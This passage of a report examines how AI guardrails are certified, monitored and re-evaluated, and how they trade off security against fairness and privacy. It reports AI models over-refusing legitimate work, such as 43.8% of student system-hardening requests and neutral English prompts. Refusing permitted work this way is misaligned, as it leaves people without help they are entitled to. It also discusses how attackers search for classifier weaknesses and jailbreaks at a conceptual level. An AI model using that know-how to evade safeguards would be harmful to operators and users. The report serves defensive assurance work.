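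*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act*, presented at the 2026 Common Criteria conference (ICCC), proposes extending the scheme to AI through a common set of requirements for systems based on machine learning. The presenters favour conventional penetration testing of AI-specific assets over attacks on the model itself. A certificate based on such testing would probably be good evidence that a system protects its weights and controls access, but weaker evidence that it resists jailbreaks.

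### Executable rules and continuous checks

Two assessors can read the same documents and reach different conclusions. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, October 2026) proposes a remedy. An assessor scores each security control from 0 to 3 by applying a fixed rubric to files such as scan reports and deployment settings. A program then calculates how feasible each known attack technique is, also from 0 to 3. The rules have version numbers, so another assessor with the same scores and rules must get the same result.

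Huang and colleagues formally verified that this program always gives an answer within the allowed range, and that a stronger control never makes an attack look more feasible. The proof covers the calculation, not the security of the system under assessment. If the rubric gives a 3 to any organization that runs an output classifier on every reply, the program will use that score even if the classifier misses half the attacks.

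Huang and colleagues tried the program on five open-source projects. When they raised the scores of some controls to 3, one project's overall risk index fell from 324 to 266 and another's from 198 to 184. The rules should produce such a drop, but changing a score doesn't make an attack harder. Separate trials with real changes to the code were more informative. Partial strengthening didn't reduce the worst risks, because they depended on controls that were still missing, which a buyer would want to know. Huang and colleagues do not offer the result as a certificate.

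Continuous assurance repeats such checks while the system is running. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that periodic audits can't keep up with AI agents that change quickly and act without supervision. Their framework links each legal duty to a claim, a control and a stream of evidence, so a failed check is passed up to the claim that depends on it. They rated their framework ready for this purpose and concluded that the thirteen existing ones fell short, but they designed the benchmark themselves.

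Computers can check evidence only if it is in a form they can read. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) adds 16 properties to an existing format for security controls, including the measure, the threshold, the period and the risk the check addresses. For example, a shop could record that its guardrail must block fewer than 1 in 200 honest requests in any week. A program could test this every night and alert the shop's auditor if the guardrail failed.

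The shop couldn't test the leak rate in the same way, because live traffic doesn't show which attacks were missed. It would have to regularly send test attacks through the running system and keep inventing new ones. Otherwise, it would only confirm that old attacks still fail.

### When the evidence goes out of date

Patel points out that when a vendor releases a security patch for a product with a Common Criteria certificate, customers must either install the patch and stop running the certified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw.

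In the European Union's version of the scheme, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) separates minor changes, which don't harm the assurance the certificate gives, from major changes, which may. A minor change needs only a maintenance report, while a major one should lead to a new evaluation. Several minor changes can together count as major, and so can a change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability.

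That last rule would be unworkable if applied literally to AI guardrails. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its classifiers every 24 hours to block new jailbreaks, which could mean 365 evaluations a year. Another part of the European scheme is a better model because it allows a certificate to cover patches that the vendor applies through a process the evaluators have already assessed, according to the rules as reproduced by Lexaris. An AI developer could similarly commit to running a fixed set of tests before each update, and the auditor would check the process and a sample of the results.

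The regulation also covers a product that hasn't changed but faces new threats. The certification body can reassess it, then confirm the certificate, change its scope or withdraw it. AI systems need this rule more than most products, because one published jailbreak can make every earlier estimate of the effort an attack takes too high. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* likewise calls for developers to revise a safety case when new jailbreaks appear or when other parts of an attack become easier.

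These events should trigger a reassessment of the shop's assistant:

| Event | Evidence that may still hold | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | The £50 refund limit and other controls outside the model | Red-team results, attested test scores, and any probe fitted to the old model |
| The vendor retrains the guardrail or moves its threshold | Test scores for the model alone | Missed attacks and false alarms, and the hash that users compare |
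| The shop adds a tool or a source of data | Tests of how well the model refuses plainly harmful requests | The threat model, permissions and resistance to prompt injection |
| Someone publishes a new jailbreak | Attestations that the guardrail runs | Whether the jailbreak works, and what an attack now costs |
| Researchers break the enclave hardware | Red-team results | Every attestation that depends on that hardware |
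| Leaks, refunds or blocked requests pass a set limit | Proofs about software that hasn't changed | The claim that depends on that limit |

Attestation helps with the first two events because a new model or guardrail has a new hash, so customers can detect a replacement if the attestation covers that component. The vendor would have to publish each new hash with its test results, or a customer's check would fail after every legitimate update. A new jailbreak doesn't change any hash, so if one appeared on 3 December, the assistant that the shop released on 1 December would still pass every attestation check while giving out addresses.

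## Where security conflicts with fairness, transparency and privacy

NIST warns that the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system can conflict, and the shop would face such conflicts as soon as it tried to make its assistant more secure. A stricter guardrail may turn away honest customers in some groups more often than in others. Keeping the guardrail's details secret prevents outsiders from checking it, and catching organised fraud may require the shop to store customers' conversations.

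### One threshold, two error rates

Toxicity classifiers have long treated dialects unequally. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) cites research from 2017 and 2019 in which moderation systems flagged African American English as offensive. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, reports that they still tended to over-flag dialects. The services relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "gays" or "Jews", so they also flagged replies to hate speech and missed hateful messages that used coded language.

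If a classifier's training data contains few harmless examples in a dialect, that dialect's words and spellings can raise a harmless message's score. Suppose the shop's 1,000 harmless test messages were all in standard English, and that writing any message in the dialect, including an attack, raises its score by 0.2. In the earlier test, 10 messages reached the blocking threshold of 0.7 and 40 reached 0.5. In the dialect, all 40 would reach 0.7, so the classifier would block 40 harmless messages in every 1,000 instead of 10.

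| Threshold | Honest messages blocked (of 1,000): standard | Honest messages blocked (of 1,000): dialect | Attacks caught (of 20): standard | Attacks caught (of 20): dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for everyone | 10 | 40 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.9 for everyone | 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| 0.7 for standard, 0.9 for dialect | 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 |

If 5% of honest messages are in the dialect, the overall false-positive rate at 0.7 is 1.15%, so the shop could easily overlook the problem. Separate thresholds would solve it in theory, but the shop would have to guess each customer's dialect, and an attacker could exploit a wrong guess. If the shop mistook an attack in standard English for dialect, it would apply the higher threshold to a message whose score the dialect had not raised, and eight of 20 such attacks would get through instead of four.

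Kim and colleagues measured a much larger gap in NSFW-T, an open-source filter for requests to image generators. At its fixed threshold of 0.5, the filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. Random typing errors barely changed the rate, even when they shifted the text's numerical representation as far as the dialects did, so the filter was reacting to the dialects rather than to unusual text in general. A language model wrote the dialect versions and no native speakers checked them, so the figures for real speakers could differ.

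The most promising remedy is to change the training data. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter on standard English alone, its false-positive rates for the five dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. When dialect examples made up 1% of the training text, the average gap was about 0.1 points. Real traffic would probably be harder to classify, because the harmful requests came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from photo captions, and a classifier can do well by telling those two styles apart. But this remedy doesn't require the operator to guess anyone's dialect, and it doesn't help attackers.

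### Errors across languages

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guardrails that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They translated the user's request into up to five other languages and changed nothing else. Medium-sized open models then tended to block more harmless actions, by up to 5.0 percentage points, and some small models missed more attacks, by up to 7.4 points. Individual requests could produce far bigger changes. Translating a request for a hotel in Paris into Turkish raised the share of the agent's steps that one guardrail blocked from 12% to 92%.

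The leading commercial models barely changed across languages. The most accurate, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts in every language and when the team removed the request. It avoided the bias by ignoring the user's request. That worked on this benchmark but would be a weakness where the verdict depends on the request, as when a £40 refund is right only if the customer asked for it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating requests before checking them, or setting a threshold for each language, but they tested neither. Separate thresholds are more practical for languages than for dialects because languages are easier to identify, though attackers can still choose which language to write in.

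Protection is sometimes weaker in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. False alarms can also be more common in English. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Both results concern the models' own refusals, not separate guardrails, but they are a good reason to measure errors in each language instead of assuming where they are more common.

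### Professions and vetted access

Some people need to discuss dangerous subjects for their work. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built raises extra false alarms on harmless science, which would probably bother a chemist more than a novelist. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. The models, all from 2024, refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack.

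The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had authorisation, compared with 11.6% of requests that didn't mention it. When the team removed the mention from the refused requests and resubmitted them, the 21.8% refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since resubmitting a refused request sometimes works even without changes. Such statements are also unreliable evidence of permission, because an attacker can type the same words.

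One remedy is to train on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. For each kind of harmful request, the company Astroware generated a harmless one with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose to train its open guardrail, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). In the company's comparison of open guardrails, its smaller model had the best average F1 score but still wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts. Matched pairs can't help when a defender and an attacker would send exactly the same request.

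Vetted access deals with that case by checking the person instead of the text. Anthropic describes exploit development and penetration testing as everyday work for security professionals, but intends Fable 5 to block both until Anthropic can better limit access to "known good actors". Approved organisations can use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, is available only through trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

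These programmes spare approved users many false alarms without opening the same abilities to everyone, but their fairness depends on who gets in. A freelance tester or a hospital with one security engineer may need the model as much as a large bank does, but have much less chance of approval. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) argues that restricted access and high prices have widened the divide between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity. Publishing the admission criteria, allowing appeals, and judging applicants by their role instead of their employer's size would help. An approved account is also worth stealing, so the company has to keep monitoring its use.

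### Publishing a guardrail

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key has to be secret, and users can quickly replace it if it leaks. By the same principle, the shop could publish its fixed rules, such as the £50 refund limit and the rule that customers can see only their own orders, without helping a thief get past them.

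A learned classifier has no key, and its mistakes are in its weights, so anyone with a copy can look for them in private. In the earlier example, an attacker whose search set off 400 flags needed 20 accounts. With a copy, the attacker could do most of that search without an account. The operator could retrain the classifier after a leak, but that takes longer than changing a key, and the new version might share many of the old one's mistakes.

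Secrecy is therefore easier to justify for a classifier than for a cipher. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects part of this reasoning by scoring a jailbreak higher once it is public. But secrecy only slows attackers, because they can learn something from every refusal. It also hinders people looking for unfairness. Kim and colleagues could retrain an open filter to learn why it failed, but they could only send prompts to OpenAI's moderation service, and they couldn't directly test the filters in commercial image generators such as Midjourney.

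Companies often publish some guardrails and keep others closed. Anyone can download Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Anthropic has published the design and test results of its Constitutional Classifiers and its list of blocked and permitted cyber uses for Fable 5, but not the classifiers' weights or the thresholds it uses in practice. It also publishes Claude's standing instructions, and does not consider it a security risk when a prompt reveals them.

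Forrester objects that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of a guardrail that affects research and security teams worldwide, without real public governance. The published list partly addresses this, since a tester whose request Fable 5 blocks can now check whether the block was intended. A sensible compromise would be to publish the policy, the design and the error rates for each group, and to give independent testers more detail. Anthropic and OpenAI already share classifier scores or monitoring details with government testers. Researchers who study fairness need similar access, but the audits of commercial filters described here were all done without it.

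### Keeping conversations to detect misuse

A guardrail that checks each conversation separately can't detect a pattern across several. If a gang used 40 accounts to claim one £50 refund each, every conversation might look honest. The shop would need to have kept the conversations to discover that all 40 customers had told the same story about a missing parcel.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for the retention rule it introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026. The company would keep all prompts and replies from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for at least 30 days. The rule overrode agreements that had promised some business customers zero data retention. According to Forrester, Anthropic wanted to catch new kinds of attack and misuse spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. It promised not to train models on the data, to log all human access, and to delete the data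 after 30 days in almost all cases, with exceptions for safety investigations and legal obligations.

Stolen passwords and access keys are a strong reason for the rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, and that Anthropic has seen such misuse. But many companies couldn't accept the rule. They would have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts, and some have strict rules about who may read legally privileged or unpublished financial information. Storing the conversations also gives attackers one more thing to steal.

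Help Net Security also points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. A shorter period would expose less data but miss slower attacks. Without evidence of how long real attacks take, outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is too long or too short.

Anthropic had predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could lose it business, Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. In August OpenAI announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and replies, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September and began releasing an early version in late November.

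Under this system, business customers still keep 30 days of conversations, but in their own cloud storage and encrypted with their own keys. According to Metz, the cloud service occasionally uses Anthropic's software to run 15-minute scans. If a scan finds signs of an attack, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't read the conversation.

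This is probably the best compromise available, because it keeps most of the detection and removes Anthropic's staff from the review. But it has weaknesses as a security measure. The customer decides how to respond, which helps little if the customer is the one misusing the model. An attacker who used keys stolen from five companies would leave traces in five separate stores, which would be harder to link than traces in a single store. Customers also have to trust that the scanning software does only what Anthropic says, though attestation could help them check.

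The new system is also only for businesses, so the customers with the most bargaining power got the most privacy. Anthropic already kept consumer-plan conversations, and Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reported in September that the June rule still applied to non-enterprise customers.

### Measures that serve several aims

Some measures avoid these conflicts. Letting the assistant access only the logged-in customer's orders improves both security and privacy, and the restriction works the same way whatever dialect the customer uses.

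An audit can also serve both security and fairness. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on harmful and harmless prompts in ten African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, which is a security weakness because attackers can choose their language. Other guardrails tended to flag harmless prompts, which is unfair to the people who speak those languages. The team then trained a small classifier on its data. With 270 million parameters, it performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. It still did worse in African languages than in English, but an operator with little computing power could run it.

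An audit can find both unequal access and weak safeguards only if it records refusals properly. *Position* (2026) argues that many fairness audits discard refusals as missing data, which hides unequal access. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also counts needless requests for clarification, since they leave the user without an answer, and finds them concentrated among users who state their identity. The opposite mistake is to count every unhelpful reply as a safe refusal. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages because their replies were garbled or incomplete, not because they had recognised the harm. Such a model may start helping with harmful requests as its language skills improve.

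The shop could run a small audit like this itself. With 1,000 honest messages from each group of customers, a gap as large as the one between 1% and 4% would almost certainly not be due to chance. If the shop also had its 300 private attacks translated into its customers' languages, it could test whether the guardrail that turns those customers away also misses more attacks in their languages.
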